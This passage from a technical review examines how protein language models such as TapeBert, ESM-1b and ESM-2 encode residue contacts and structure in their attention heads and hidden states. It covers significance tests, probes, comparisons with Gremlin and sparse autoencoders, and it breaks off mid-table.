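The researchers suggest, but don't test, that some of the mismatches may not be errors, because the model may have learned a notion of interaction that differs from the 8-angstrom rule.

They illustrated the head by drawing its attention onto the structure of a TIM barrel, a ring of strands surrounded by helices. This protein was designed from scratch, so it has no natural family whose coevolution the model could have learned directly. But it is highly symmetric and built from repeats, so a head that links matching positions in repeated stretches of sequence could also draw long lines across the structure. Pomerants, Nikankin and colleagues (2026), in *Induction Meets Biology*, traced how ESM-3 fills in a masked residue when a similar segment occurs elsewhere in the protein, and found a small group of heads that link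 positions this way. The evidence that the head follows contacts is therefore its score over 5,000 proteins rather than this picture.

### Heads that favour certain amino acids

Many attention heads in TapeBert focus on particular amino acids. Vig and colleagues computed the share of each head's large attention weights that falls on each of the 20 amino acids. For 16 of them, at least one head has a share above 25 percent. Head 1-11 puts 98.3 percent of its large weights on proline, which makes up 4.6 percent of residues, and head 11-6 puts 83.2 percent on cysteine, which makes up 1.3 percent.

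A head could have memorised a few letters, or it could have learned something about the chemistry behind them. To find out, the researchers compared attention with BLOSUM62, a table that scores how readily one amino acid replaces another in related proteins. For each amino acid they listed the share of attention it receives from every head, which gives 144 numbers in TapeBert. They then correlated the lists for each of the 190 pairs of amino acids. If two amino acids attract attention from the same heads, their correlation is high. Finally, they compared these 190 values with the BLOSUM62 scores, and the correlation was 0.73. (The first version of the paper, with its different score, had 0.80.)

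The pattern also appears in single heads. Head 12-8 is the top head for both arginine and lysine, which are positively charged and together receive 92.6 percent of its large weights. Head 12-3 is the top head for tyrosine and phenylalanine, which both have a ring in their side chain. Head 12-7 is the top head for serine and threonine, which both have a hydroxyl group.

So TapeBert groups amino acids roughly as evolution does. A model can learn this without any knowledge of structure, because amino acids that replace each other appear in similar sequence contexts, and learning which ones are interchangeable helps it predict masked amino acids. But if attention depends so heavily on the kind of amino acid, that dependence could also explain part of a head's alignment with contacts.

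### Could the scores be luck?

Checking hundreds of heads and reporting only the best one inflates the score. If each of TapeBert's 144 heads had 100 large weights placed at random, the average score would be 1.3 percent, but the best head would typically reach about 5 percent.

Vig and colleagues therefore tested the top ten heads of each model for significance. They used a two-proportion z-test, which compares the share of large weights that fall on contacts with the share of all pairs that are contacts. Even with the minimum of 100 large weights, the standard error around the background rate of 1.3 percent is about 1.1 points, so a score of 44.7 percent would be some 38 standard errors above that rate. The Bonferroni correction accounts for searching many heads by multiplying each p-value by the number of heads searched. After correction, all ten heads in every model had p-values below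 0.00001, which for TapeBert requires an uncorrected p-value below about 0.00000007.

The test treats every weight as an independent draw, but the weights aren't quite independent. A head that links two neighbouring strands in one protein will probably hit several contacts at once, so the true p-values are larger than the reported ones. Even so, the best heads beat chance by too wide a margin for luck to be a serious explanation.

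### The null models

A significance test only compares a head with random pairs. The researchers first tried two kinds of null model to see what an uninformative model would produce, one with random parameters and one trained on sequences with shuffled residues. Neither kind produced any weights above the threshold in any protein.

Random parameters are unlikely to produce large attention weights. In a chain of 214 residues, attention spread evenly gives each position a weight of about 0.005. For one position to reach 0.3 while the others stay equal, its scaled match with the query has to exceed theirs by about 4.5, which makes its weight about 90 times each of theirs. In shuffled sequences, no position is more useful than any other for predicting a masked residue, so training doesn't favor such a gap. The result shows that large weights appear only after training on real sequences. Vig and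 colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't help explain which positions receive those weights.

They therefore kept the trained models and shuffled each head's attention weights. For each residue, they randomly reordered the row of weights from that residue to all the others. A row of 0.3, 0.2, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.0 might become 0.2, 0.0, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1. Each row still sums to 1 and keeps its large weights, but those weights are now at random positions in the same protein.

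In the hairpin example, each large weight from residue 1, 2 or 9 would have a one-in-ten chance of landing on a contact. Those from residues 3 and 7 would have none, because neither has a contact that counts. The expected score is 0.4 out of 6, or 6.7 percent. This is higher than the background of 4 percent because most of the head's large weights come from residues that have contacts. A head can therefore score above the background even if its large weights land on partners at random. The shuffled baseline accounts for this, and for heads that are active mainly in small proteins, where a larger share of pairs are in contact.

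In the shuffled baseline, the top head for proline had 7.6 percent of its large weights on proline, compared with 98.3 percent in the original model, and no head put more than 15 percent on any one amino acid. The original model had the higher figure for every amino acid except glutamine, where it had 7.1 percent and the shuffled baseline had 9.2.

### What shuffling leaves open

Shuffling a row of attention weights randomizes which positions they fall on. If the original head matches contacts better than the shuffled one, its choice of targets must carry some information about contacts, but a very simple rule for choosing targets could also produce this result.

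One such rule is to attend a fixed distance along the chain. In the slides for their conference talk, Vig and colleagues show a TapeBert head that attends to the previous residue and another that attends to the residue five places ahead. Both score zero because contacts must be at least six residues apart. *Disentangling Direct from Indirect Co-Evolution of Residues in Protein Alignments* reports that the share of pairs in contact falls rapidly with distance along the chain, so among the pairs that count, those just above the minimum are the most likely to touch. If 10 percent of pairs seven residues apart were contacts, a head that attended seven places ahead would score 10 percent, nearly eight times the background, without using anything about the fold. After shuffling, its score would fall to roughly the background.

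A fixed distance is still unlikely to explain a score of 44.7 percent. At the background rate, a chain of 214 residues has about 300 contacts, and more than 90 of them would have to be exactly seven positions apart to produce that score.

Amino-acid preference is harder to rule out. Cysteines often bond in pairs, and bonded cysteines are in contact. A protein might have four cysteines that form two bonds, each between residues far apart in the chain. A head that linked each cysteine to one of the other three at random would be right 33 percent of the time, about 25 times the background, just because cysteines tend to touch each other. Head 12-4 is not the top head for any amino acid in TapeBert, which is evidence against such a simple rule, but it could still favour a mixture of amino acids, such as the water-repelling ones that cluster in a protein's core.

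Both kinds of pattern are common in these models. Of the 149 heads that Pomerants and colleagues consistently found to matter for completing repeats in ESM-3, 99 mostly attend at fixed distances and 43 favour certain amino acids. Hart, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Protein Language Models Diverge from Natural Language*, show how to measure the two influences. They approximate the match between a query at position i and a key at position j, before the softmax, as

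$$w_{ij} \approx a(i-j) + b(k_j) + c(q_i)$$

where a depends only on the distance, b on the residue receiving attention (including its context) and c on the residue giving it. They fitted this to 1,000 proteins in four models, including ProtBert, ProtAlbert and ProtXLNet, and found that it reproduces a major portion of the attention. The balance between distance and residue varied widely from head to head and from protein to protein.

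None of the three terms can represent a link between two particular residues. A head that picks out the partner of residue 10 from several similar candidates at similar distances must use the remainder, which the three terms don't capture. A better baseline would keep a, b and c and shuffle only the remainder, or compare each strongly linked pair with pairs of the same amino acids at the same distance. Hart and colleagues didn't compare their components with contacts, but Vig and colleagues have released code for all five models, so both tests are feasible.

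### How few pairs the score covers

Because each row sums to 1, at most three weights in a row can exceed 0.3. Across the 5,000 proteins, this limits any head to about 3.2 million large weights out of more than 228 million entries, or 1.4 percent. A head could qualify with far fewer, since the minimum is 100 weights, or one for every 50 proteins. A head that put nearly all its attention on the end marker and strongly linked only a few obvious pairs could get an excellent score while missing almost every contact.

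Thorstenson's scoring method closes much of this gap. It measures each head's P@L/2 on long-range pairs, so a head can't score well by attending strongly to only a few pairs. Because these pairs are at least 24 positions apart, attention at a short fixed distance can explain little of the score. Before ranking, Thorstenson applies average product correction to each attention map, which removes much of the advantage of positions that receive attention from everywhere. A preference for particular amino acid pairs, such as cysteine with cysteine, could remain after this correction.

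Under these conditions, the best single head in the 650-million-parameter ESM-2 had a precision of 0.678 on 200 proteins from a standard benchmark. Precision was 0.396 on 29 proteins chosen to have no close relatives in the training data. This is still high for contacts this far apart, and it is better evidence than the alignment score that a single head can track contacts. How much the signal concentrates in one head varies between models. In the smallest ESM-2, the best head overall was also the best for more than 65 percent of individual proteins, but this was true for fewer than half in the 650-million-parameter version.

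### Association and use

Vig and colleagues describe these results as associations, so they leave open whether attention to contacts affects the model's predictions. Head 12-4 is in the last layer, so the information it brings to position i goes almost directly into the prediction for that position. This makes the head well placed to affect predictions, but other heads might supply the same information.

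Switching off contact heads tests whether a model uses them. *RumiFold* (2026) describes this test on Qwen, a text model retrained to fold proteins. Removing the four heads that best matched contacts lowered the model's accuracy by 0.16 on lDDT, a scale from 0 to 1 for how well a predicted structure reproduces local distances. Removing four random heads did not lower it. The contact heads therefore matter in that model, but it learned from structures, so the result doesn't show whether a model trained only to fill in amino acids uses its contact heads in the same way.

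## How accurately can contacts be read from attention, and how much does the probe add?

Combining many heads gives a better contact map than any single head. In 2020, Rao and colleagues predicted contacts from a weighted sum of ESM-1b's attention maps, and their predictions were slightly more precise than those of Gremlin, the Potts model program, with its best alignments. They set the weights using known structures, so some of the accuracy could have come from the probe. Variations on the experiment suggest that researchers need the structures mainly to identify which heads to read, and that structures for a handful of proteins are enough.

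### From 660 maps to one

ESM-1b has 33 layers of 20 heads, so a single pass over a protein produces 660 attention maps. Rao and colleagues first make each map symmetric, because a contact has no direction. For example, averaging a weight of 0.5 from residue 10 to residue 90 with a weight of 0.1 the other way gives the pair a score of 0.3. They then apply APC to each map, as Gremlin does to its couplings. Each pair of residues now has 660 scores, and logistic regression turns them into a probability of contact:

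$$p_{ij} = \sigma\Big(\beta_0 + \sum_{m=1}^{33}\sum_{h=1}^{20} \beta_{mh}\,a^{mh}_{ij}\Big)$$

Here $a^{mh}_{ij}$ is the corrected score from head h of layer m, and $\beta_{mh}$ is that head's weight. Suppose the offset $\beta_0$ is −4 and only two heads have nonzero weights. One has a weight of 10 and a score of 0.6, and the other has a weight of −5 and a score of 0.2. The sum is −4 + 6 − 1 = 1, and the probability of contact is 0.73.

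The researchers fitted the probe by looking for weights that make the known contacts probable, with a penalty on the sum of the weights' absolute values. This L1 penalty pushes many weights to exactly zero. They fitted the probe on 20 proteins, using pairs of amino acids at least six positions apart, used 20 more proteins to help choose its settings, and tested it on 14,842 others.

The probe can add little of its own, because it applies the same formula to every pair in every protein and doesn't receive the amino acids, their positions or the scores of neighbouring pairs. A deep network trained on structures could detect that two strands lie side by side and fill in the contacts missing between them, but the probe can't.

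The probe is also small, with 661 parameters. A protein of 200 residues has 18,915 pairs at least six positions apart, or about 29 per parameter. That ratio overstates the available data a little, because only about 260 of the pairs would be contacts at the 1.3 percent rate in Vig and colleagues' data. A probe fitted on one such protein has more weights than contacts, so it needs the penalty to avoid fitting noise. Any noise it did fit would lower its score on the test proteins.

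### The comparison with Gremlin

Rao and colleagues ran Gremlin twice, once on alignments built from ESM-1b's own training sequences and once on larger alignments that include metagenomic sequences. The table gives P@L in percent for three ranges of separation.

| Method | 6 to 11 apart | 12 to 23 apart | 24 or more apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gremlin, ESM-1b's sequences | 15.2 | 18.1 | 31.3 |
| Gremlin, larger alignments | 17.2 | 21.1 | 39.3 |
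| TapeBert | 9.9 | 10.0 | 11.2 |
| ESM-1, 12 layers | 15.2 | 18.1 | 23.7 |
| ProtBert-BFD | 20.4 | 24.3 | 34.1 |
| ESM-1, 34 layers | 20.3 | 23.8 | 34.7 |
| ESM-1b | 21.6 | 26.2 | 41.1 |

With the same sequences available to both, ESM-1b leads Gremlin by 9.8 points on long-range contacts. When Gremlin uses the larger alignments, the lead falls to 1.8 points, and ESM-1b does better on 55 percent of the proteins. Its advantage is clearest where the alignment has fewer than 1,000 sequences. However, every protein in the benchmark has known relatives. The smallest alignment has 100 sequences, according to Rao (2021) in *Training, Evaluating, and Understanding Evolutionary Models for Protein Sequences*.

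Two of the weaker models, TapeBert and the 12-layer ESM-1, provide a check on the probe. Both have 144 heads, so the probe has the same number of weights for each, and Rao and colleagues fitted both probes on 20 proteins. The probe gets 11.2 percent from TapeBert and 23.7 percent from ESM-1. If it worked out contacts from generic patterns, such as heads that favour certain amino acids, it should also do well on TapeBert, which has many such heads. The difference must therefore come from what the two language models learned.

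TapeBert scores this low even though nearly 45 percent of the large attention weights in its head 12-4 fall on contacts, because predicting L long-range contacts in every protein is a much harder test.

### Taking the supervision away

Rao and colleagues then reduced what the probe could learn from structures. These are the long-range P@L scores for ESM-1b:

| Version of the probe | P@L (percent) |
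|---|---|
| 20 training proteins | 41.1 |
| 10 training proteins | 40.8 |
| 1 training protein | 39.2 |
| 20 proteins labelled by Gremlin, no structures | 39.9 |
| Plain average of the top 10 heads | 38.5 |
| Plain average of the top 5 heads | 35.0 |
| Top head alone | 29.3 |

A single training protein costs less than two points in the main run, but that run was somewhat lucky. The researchers fitted 100 probes on different single proteins and got a mean of 35.6, a median of 38.4 and a standard deviation of 8.9. Most proteins therefore work well as the only example, while a few work badly and pull down the mean. With 20 proteins the choice hardly matters, and the standard deviation is 0.3. (The paper gives the mean for 20 proteins as 40.1 in one place and 41.0 in another. Only 41.0 is possible, because a mean can't lie more than one standard deviation from the median, which was 41.1.)

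For the averages, the researchers used the fitted probe only to pick the heads, then discarded its weights. An equal-weight average of ten heads comes within three points of the full probe. The top head alone is only two points below Gremlin with the same sequences.

The version without structures is the best evidence of where the contacts came from. Rao and colleagues ran Gremlin on 20 alignments, labelled its top L pairs in each protein as contacts, and fitted the probe to those labels. Many of the labels were wrong, because many of Gremlin's top pairs don't touch, but the probe was still slightly more precise than Gremlin at all three ranges. This can happen because Gremlin's mistakes differ from protein to protein, while the probe uses one set of weights for all of them. Mistakes that don't correlate with any head's attention have little effect on those weights.

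A probe can't learn how proteins fold from one structure or from Gremlin's predictions. Both versions still use some structural information, because the researchers tuned the penalty on known structures, but one setting can't encode much about contacts. The Gremlin version doesn't show what the heads track. Gremlin detects coevolution, so a head that attends to coevolving pairs would get a large weight whether or not the model represents anything about the fold.

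Reading attention also takes far fewer examples than reading hidden states. Rao and colleagues fitted a probe to ESM-1b's final hidden states. It has about 1.3 million weights and scores each pair of residues by multiplying two learned projections of their vectors. They compared it with the attention probe on 15 targets from CASP13, a blind structure-prediction contest, in the category for proteins without a similar known structure. With 20 training proteins, the hidden-state probe reached a long-range P@L of 11.2 percent and the attention probe 18.6. With 14,257, the hidden-state probe reached 20.1. Gremlin scored 16.8. With only 15 targets, gaps of one or two points mean little, but the two probes differ by 7.4 points at 20 proteins.

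### What the weights show

The fitted probe gave non-zero weight to 102 of ESM-1b's 660 heads. This number depends on the penalty, so it shouldn't be read as the number of contact heads. When Thorstenson fitted the same kind of probe to the 650-million-parameter ESM-2, 54 heads kept non-zero weight under a strong penalty and 592 under a weak one, but precision differed by only about one point.

Some heads with a nonzero weight do not attend to contacts. A negative weight means that attention from that head counts against a contact. Rao and colleagues also fitted separate probes for contacts at four ranges, the shortest covering pairs three to five positions apart. One head had a strongly positive weight for these local contacts and a strongly negative one for long-range contacts. Another 104 heads were informative at just one of the four ranges. Two heads were among the ten most heavily weighted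 at all four.

Attention also carries information about local shape. A similar probe labeled each residue as helix, strand or neither, using the residue's attention scores with positions up to five away. After training on 100 proteins, it labeled 79.3 percent of residues correctly.

### When the predictions are wrong

The probe's probabilities are fairly reliable. Rao and colleagues grouped pairs into 20 bins by predicted probability and compared the predictions in each bin with the share of pairs that were actually contacts. The mean squared error was 0.014, or a typical gap of about 12 percentage points. This tests calibration directly, unlike the correlation that Vig and colleagues reported for head 12-4.

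Most false positives lie one to four steps from a true contact on the map, counting along rows and columns, and a slightly different definition of contact might include some of them. But in 52.5 percent of proteins, at least one pair with a predicted probability of 0.9 or more was over four steps from the nearest true contact.

Some of these errors may be real contacts between separate chains. In one protein, the probe predicted a group of contacts around residues 215 and 415 that don't exist within the folded chain. This protein works as a pair of identical chains, and the predicted residues touch where the two chains meet. The benchmark counts such pairs as errors, although they matter for the protein's function and can coevolve like any other contact. The researchers didn't measure how common such cases are. In another protein, built from repeated segments, the probe predicted a band of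 false contacts between residues about 30 positions apart. Gremlin predicted the same band and several more.

### MSA Transformer and ESM-2

Giving ESM-1b more sequences from the protein's family helps only a little. Rao and colleagues ran the model on 64 sequences from the alignment and averaged the contact maps, which raised long-range P@L from 41.1 to 42.6 percent. Training the model further on each family added 1.6 points on average.

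MSA Transformer, a later model from the same group, takes a whole alignment as input and gains much more. Its attention alternates between the rows and columns of the alignment. All rows share one attention map per head, so each map describes the family rather than one member. With the same kind of probe, again fitted on 20 structures, it reaches a long-range P@L of 57.4 percent, according to a copy of the ESM documentation on Ecosyste.ms.

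This result is weaker evidence of what a model has stored, because the coevolution is already in the input. Rao tested how much MSA Transformer relies on that coevolution and how much on patterns learned in training, using alignments of 1,024 sequences. The model's precision was 52.9 percent before shuffling. Shuffling the residues within each column destroys coevolution but keeps each column's composition, and it lowered precision to 15.9 percent. Shuffling the order of the columns keeps coevolution but makes the sequences unlike any natural protein, and it lowered precision to 27.9 percent. MSA Transformer therefore uses both sources. ESM-1b, which takes no alignment as input, fell to the level of random guessing when its positions were shuffled.

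ESM-2 again uses single sequences, and Lin and colleagues read its contacts with the contact head mentioned earlier, a linear combination of attention maps. Its 150-million-parameter version performs about as well as ESM-1b, which is more than four times as large. Precision levels off in the smaller models for proteins with many related sequences in the training data, but keeps rising with model size for proteins with few. The contact head never receives the amino acids directly, but its output depends heavily on them. When Batra and Keluskar consistently renamed all 20 amino acids in nine proteins, only 2.8 percent of the head's original long-range predictions remained, compared with 79.3 percent when they swapped amino acids only within chemically similar groups.

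### Averaging without weights

Thorstenson's method, from June 2026, does away with fitted weights. It scores every head by its long-range P@L/2 on ten proteins with known structures, takes the K best heads, and averages their maps:

$$S_{ij} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} A^{(k)}_{ij}$$

$A^{(k)}$ is the map of the k-th best head after symmetrising and APC. The table shows results on 200 proteins from Zhang and colleagues' benchmark. Its last column gives the share of proteins whose best head is also the best head overall. Elnaggar's group trained ProtT5-XL to restore missing stretches of sequence, and AMPLIFY is another masked language model.

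| Model | Best head | Average of 10 heads | Best head also best for the protein |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESM-2, 8 million | 0.249 | 0.211 | 69% |
| ESM-2, 35 million | 0.455 | 0.483 | 82% |
| ESM-2, 150 million | 0.626 | 0.667 | 83% |
| ESM-2, 650 million | 0.678 | 0.762 | 45% |
| ESM-2, 3 billion | 0.722 | 0.790 | 79% |
| ESM-1b | 0.564 | 0.661 | 42% |
| ProtT5-XL | 0.644 | 0.727 | 27% |
| AMPLIFY, 350 million | 0.510 | 0.539 | 70% |
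| ProGen2-xlarge | 0.193 | 0.112 | 70% |

These high scores come from a benchmark whose proteins have relatives in the training data. The ten-head average for the 650-million-parameter ESM-2 is 0.459 on the 29 proteins without close relatives in the training data, and only 0.166 on free-modelling targets from CASP14, which are longer and harder.

The 29 proteins also provided the most direct measurement of what the labels contribute. Thorstenson compared five ways of reading the same ESM-2 model:

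| Method | Use of structures | P@L/2 |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 660 heads | none | 0.163 |
| Average of all heads in the last 30 percent of layers | none | 0.303 |
| Best single head | choosing the head | 0.396 |
| Logistic regression | fitting all the weights | 0.457 |
| Average of 10 heads | choosing the heads | 0.459 |

Choosing which attention heads to use accounts for nearly 30 points, and fitting weights adds no measurable improvement. In Rao and colleagues' results, the fitted probe did slightly better than plain averages, at 41.1 percent against 38.5, although Thorstenson writes that they had also found plain averages better.

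The 30-point gain requires little information from the labels. Picking ten heads out of 660 takes about 72 bits, whereas specifying 260 contacts among the 18,915 pairs of a single 200-residue protein takes about 2,000. The list of heads therefore can't contain the contact maps of the test proteins, and it is the same for all of them. Finding it also takes few proteins. Rankings based on three proteins shared most of their top ten heads with a ranking based on 50, and averages over the heads they selected were just as precise.

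Leaving out APC changed the ten-head average by less than half a point, although APC matters a good deal for Potts models.

The method also works on ESM Cambrian. On the 200-protein benchmark, the best single head scores 0.721 in the 300-million-parameter version and 0.747 in the 600-million one. Averaging ten heads in the smaller version gives about 0.76, the same as for an ESM-2 with twice as many parameters. EvolutionaryScale trained these models after the test structures came out, so some of the improvement over ESM-2 could come from training on those proteins or their relatives. Comparisons within one model are safer. On the 29 newer proteins, averaging heads scores higher than the categorical Jacobian, which infers contacts from changes in the model's predictions, by 6 points for the smaller version and 8 for the larger.

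### Concentrated and diffuse heads

Thorstenson sorts the models into two groups using the last column of the table. In "concentrated" models, the same head is best for at least 65 percent of proteins, and Thorstenson argues that including more heads mostly adds noise. In "diffuse" models, different heads are best for different proteins, and averaging seven to ten of them helps.

The smallest ESM-2 and AMPLIFY fit this account, since both do best with three heads. But the 35-million, 150-million and 3-billion-parameter versions of ESM-2 also count as concentrated, and they do best with 7 to 20. The paper treats only the 3-billion version as an exception.

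The measure probably fails because it records which head is best but not by how much. A head can be the best for 83 percent of proteins while several others are almost as good. If those heads make different mistakes, averaging them cancels some of the errors. Even the more diffuse models rely on few heads. In the 650-million-parameter ESM-2, the best head overall ranks among the top three for 93 percent of proteins and the top ten for practically all of them. Contact information is spread over a small group of heads, more evenly in some models than in others.

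Why particular heads take on this role is unclear. *RumiFold*, which retrained the text model Qwen to fold proteins, offers a hint. It examined eight versions of the retrained model, five of them closely related. Each had 29 to 75 contact heads, and ten heads were contact heads in all eight versions. Seven of those ten had matched repeated words or symbols in the original text model, so retraining seems to have repurposed them to find contacts. Nobody has shown that contact heads develop in a similar way in models trained only on sequences.

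### Left-to-right models

Apart from Qwen and ProGen2 in the table, all the models so far can use residues on both sides of the one they predict. *ProGen2* (Nijkamp, Ruffolo and colleagues, 2022) introduced a family of models with up to 6.4 billion parameters. These models predict each residue only from the ones before it, and contacts are much harder to find in their attention. In ProGen2-xlarge, the largest version, the best head has a precision of 0.193, compared with 0.678 in an ESM-2 model a tenth of its size, and averaging ten heads lowers precision to 0.112. In the 2.7-billion-parameter version, the best head scores 0.033 on a different set of 50 proteins.

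A model that reads left to right can still yield a contact map. Position 90 can attend to position 10, though not the reverse, and the map needs only one weight per pair. Training also still gives the model an incentive to learn contacts, because if two residues coevolve, knowing the earlier one helps to predict the later one. Thorstenson suggests, however, that the incentive to develop heads for a symmetric relation such as contact is weaker when a model sees only the residues to the left.

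Part of the drop could also come from how the method reads the attention maps. A masked model predicts residue 90 from the hidden state at position 90. A left-to-right model predicts it from the hidden state at position 89, so a head that uses the contact between residues 10 and 90 may put its weight on the pair 10 and 89 instead. The procedure Thorstenson describes doesn't correct for this shift. The effect would be easy to test, but it is unlikely to explain the whole drop, because contacts tend to cluster and a map that is off by one should still hit many of them.

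Thorstenson lists other confounds in the comparison. ProGen2 differs from the other models in architecture, training data, size and year as well as training task, and both versions tested belong to the same family. The larger version outperforms the smaller, so sheer size isn't the problem. ProtXLNet, which predicts residues in varying orders, learns to use context from both sides, and 44.5 percent of the large attention weights in its best head were on contacts. That fits the idea that context from both sides matters more than filling in masked residues, though the measure was different. To isolate the cause, researchers would have to train the same architecture on the same sequences twice, once left to right and once with masking.

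## What do linear probes find in the hidden states?

Linear probes find secondary structure in the early layers of a protein language model, and contacts and binding sites in deeper ones. TapeBert's hidden states contain information about contacts several layers before its attention maps do. Hidden states are harder to interpret than attention maps, though, because probing them takes far more fitted weights, and even a network with random parameters keeps some information about the sequence in every vector. A probe's score is therefore not very informative without a baseline.

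### Reading a property of one residue

Secondary structure belongs to a single residue, so the probe reads one hidden state $h_i$ at a time. It computes a score for each class c (helix, strand or turn) and converts the scores into probabilities with a softmax:

$$p_i(c) = \frac{\exp(w_c \cdot h_i + b_c)}{\sum_{c'} \exp(w_{c'} \cdot h_i + b_{c'})}$$

TapeBert's hidden states have 768 numbers each, so a probe for three classes has 2,307 parameters. The probe's only input is $h_i$, so any information it uses about neighbouring residues must already be in $h_i$.

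### Reading a property of a pair

A contact probe has to combine the hidden states of two residues, and a weighted sum of them isn't enough. Suppose one component x of the vector is +1 for a positive charge and −1 for a negative one, and that residues with opposite charges touch. The sum $a x_i + c x_j$ gives the two opposite-charge pairs scores of a − c and c − a, and the two equal-charge pairs scores of a + c and −a − c. Both sets of scores average zero, so no choice of weights can rank both opposite-charge pairs above both equal-charge ones. The product $x_i x_j$ separates the two kinds of pair, because it is −1 for opposite charges and +1 for equal ones.

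Vig and colleagues therefore gave their contact probe the differences and the products of matching components:

$$p_{ij} = \sigma\big(u \cdot (h_i - h_j) + v \cdot (h_i \odot h_j) + b\big)$$

Here $\odot$ multiplies the two vectors component by component. Swapping i and j reverses the sign of the difference term, but contact is symmetric, so the products should do most of the work. They can only match a component with itself. If component 3 marks lysine and component 7 marks glutamate, the probe can't reward a high value of 3 in one residue together with a high value of 7 in the other. A bilinear form can, because it has a weight for every combination of components:

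$$p_{ij} = \sigma\big(h_i^T W h_j + b\big)$$

For TapeBert, W would have 589,824 entries. Researchers can reduce this number by writing W as $P^TQ$, where P and Q have few rows, which makes the score $(Ph_i)\cdot(Qh_j)$. Rao and colleagues' hidden-state probe for ESM-1b had this form, and its size helps explain why it needed many more training proteins than the attention probe.

An attention head computes the same kind of score when it compares a query with a key. A head that attends to residues in contact is in effect a bilinear contact probe whose weights were learned through masked language modelling instead of from known structures.

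### What a score has to beat

In 2019, Rives, Goyal and colleagues trained transformers on up to 250 million sequences and applied linear projections to their outputs. According to Vig and colleagues, these projections recovered structural and functional properties of proteins. The review *Generative models for protein sequence modeling* lists secondary structure, contacts and remote homology (recognising distantly related proteins) among the tests.

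Only the margin by which a probe beats the relevant baseline is evidence of what the language model learned, because simpler sources could supply part of the probe's accuracy. Some amino acids are more common in helices than others, so a probe given only the amino acid will beat chance at predicting secondary structure. An n-gram baseline adds a few residues on either side and measures how well short stretches of sequence predict structure. A sequence profile, which lists how often each amino acid occurs in each column of an alignment, supplies evolutionary information without a neural network. An untrained transformer shows what the architecture contributes, because its attention mixes information between positions even with random parameters.

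That margin can be very small. *Disentangling Protein Family Signals in Protein Language Models* compared hidden states within and between six Pfam families, using ESM-2, ProtBert and two other models. Proteins from the same family should have more similar hidden states. When the amino acids in each sequence were shuffled, the similarities closely tracked those of the real sequences and often matched or exceeded them. A shuffled protein would almost never keep its original fold, so this kind of similarity within families isn't evidence of structural knowledge.

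### Layer by layer in TapeBert

Vig and colleagues fitted a separate probe to the hidden states after each of TapeBert's 12 layers. For secondary structure, they trained on 8,678 proteins and tested on 2,170. For contacts, they trained on 25,299 and tested on 224. They also fitted a contact probe to each layer's attention weights. They scored contacts by P@L/5 and secondary structure by F1, which combines precision with recall, the share of true cases found. The two scales differ, so the curves should be compared by where they rise rather than by their height.

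The hidden states encoded secondary structure in the lower layers, and fully encoded contacts and binding sites only in deeper ones. This order makes sense because recognising a contact takes more context than recognising a helix. Contact information built up gradually across layers in the hidden states, but in the attention weights it appeared mainly in the last one or two layers.

The difference arises partly from what attention weights and hidden states record. Attention weights describe where information moves in a single layer, and the model does not carry them forward, while hidden states accumulate the contributions of all the layers so far. A middle layer can therefore store information that helps identify contacts without moving any information between the residues that touch. For example, head 12-4 computes its queries and keys from the hidden states that leave layer 11, so those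 states must already contain whatever the head needs to match touching residues, in a form that one bilinear step can use.

The gradual rise in the probe's precision could come from better descriptions of single residues, even if the middle layers don't encode which residues touch. For example, the hidden states might record only that a residue is in a strand and buried in the protein's core. Two such residues are more likely to touch than a random pair, so a probe could beat chance by multiplying their descriptions. Its precision would improve as the descriptions did. Testing the probe on pairs matched for burial and secondary structure would show how much of its precision comes from descriptions of single residues.

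The hidden-state probe is also larger, with 1,536 weights per layer compared with the attention probe's 12, one per head. Vig and colleagues argue that using one metric for both probes allows a direct comparison of how much information the attention weights and hidden states contain. But the larger probe can combine many more weak signals, so it is safer to compare the shapes of the curves than their heights. The hidden-state probe is the same size at every layer, so its capacity can't explain why its curve rises from layer to layer. Some of the rise could still come from repeated mixing of positions, which also happens in an untrained network.

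### The same order in other models

Whitfield, Marty and colleagues at Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal, found a similar progression in *High-resolution dissection of concept acquisition in different families of protein language models* (2026). They probed every layer of eight ESM-2 and AMPLIFY models for 22 concepts taken from annotations of human proteins. Probes for basic chemical properties and short sequence motifs worked best on early layers, those for protein domains on middle layers, and those for secondary structure on later layers. How well linear probes could read these concepts depended more on training data and compute than on the number of parameters.

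ESM Cambrian shows a related split. In *Language Modeling Materializes a World Model of Protein Biology*, a set of slides on Biohub's paper of the same name, Yoo reports that in the largest model, enzyme class is clearest in the middle layers and long-range contacts in the later ones. The contact probe, trained on 20 proteins, uses attention maps, so its late peak matches TapeBert's attention curve but doesn't show at which layer contact information enters the hidden states.

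The last layer is not always the best one to probe. It is used to predict amino acids, and information about the whole protein may become less accessible as the model narrows its output to 20 options. According to Biohub's *ESMC Sparse Autoencoders*, hidden states about 75 percent of the way through the model often generalise best to other tasks.

### Finding features without choosing labels

A linear probe can find only the properties researchers choose to look for, whereas a sparse autoencoder is trained on the hidden states alone. This small network represents each hidden state with a few features from a large dictionary, and researchers then work out what those features respond to.

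Given a hidden state $h$, the autoencoder computes feature activations $f$ and uses them to reconstruct the hidden state:

$$f = \text{ReLU}(W_{enc}h + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{h} = b + \sum_k f_k\, d_k$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and $d_k$ is the direction in the hidden state that belongs to feature k. Training minimises

$$\|h - \hat{h}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_k f_k$$

The first term penalises errors in the reconstruction, and the second pushes most activations to zero. Some autoencoders drop the second term and keep only the K largest activations, a method called TopK.

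The dictionary is large because of superposition, the idea that a network can store more concepts than it has neurons (single components of the hidden state) by giving each concept a direction that overlaps slightly with others. One neuron then responds to several unrelated concepts. If only a few concepts are active at a time, an autoencoder may be able to separate them.

In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) trained autoencoders on each of the six layers of the smallest ESM-2, using hidden states from 5 million proteins. Each autoencoder expanded a layer's 320 neurons into 10,240 features. To label the features, they compared each feature's activations with 433 concepts from Swiss-Prot, a database of expert-reviewed protein annotations. They chose matches between features and concepts on 25,000 proteins, checked them on 25,000 others, and kept only those with an F1 above 0.5 on both sets.

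They calculated precision by residue, as in the usual F1, but recall by domain, so a feature gets full credit for a domain if it is active on any residue in it. One feature activates on just two conserved positions in tyrosine recombinases, enzymes that cut and rejoin DNA. It had perfect precision on the 45 of these enzymes in the test set, but its ordinary recall was 0.011 because their domains are hundreds of residues long. Counting recall by domain raises its F1 from 0.02 to 1.0. The change is reasonable for finding domain detectors, but a match doesn't show that the feature activates across the whole domain.

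| What the researchers matched | Candidates per layer | Matches in the best layer | Distinct concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
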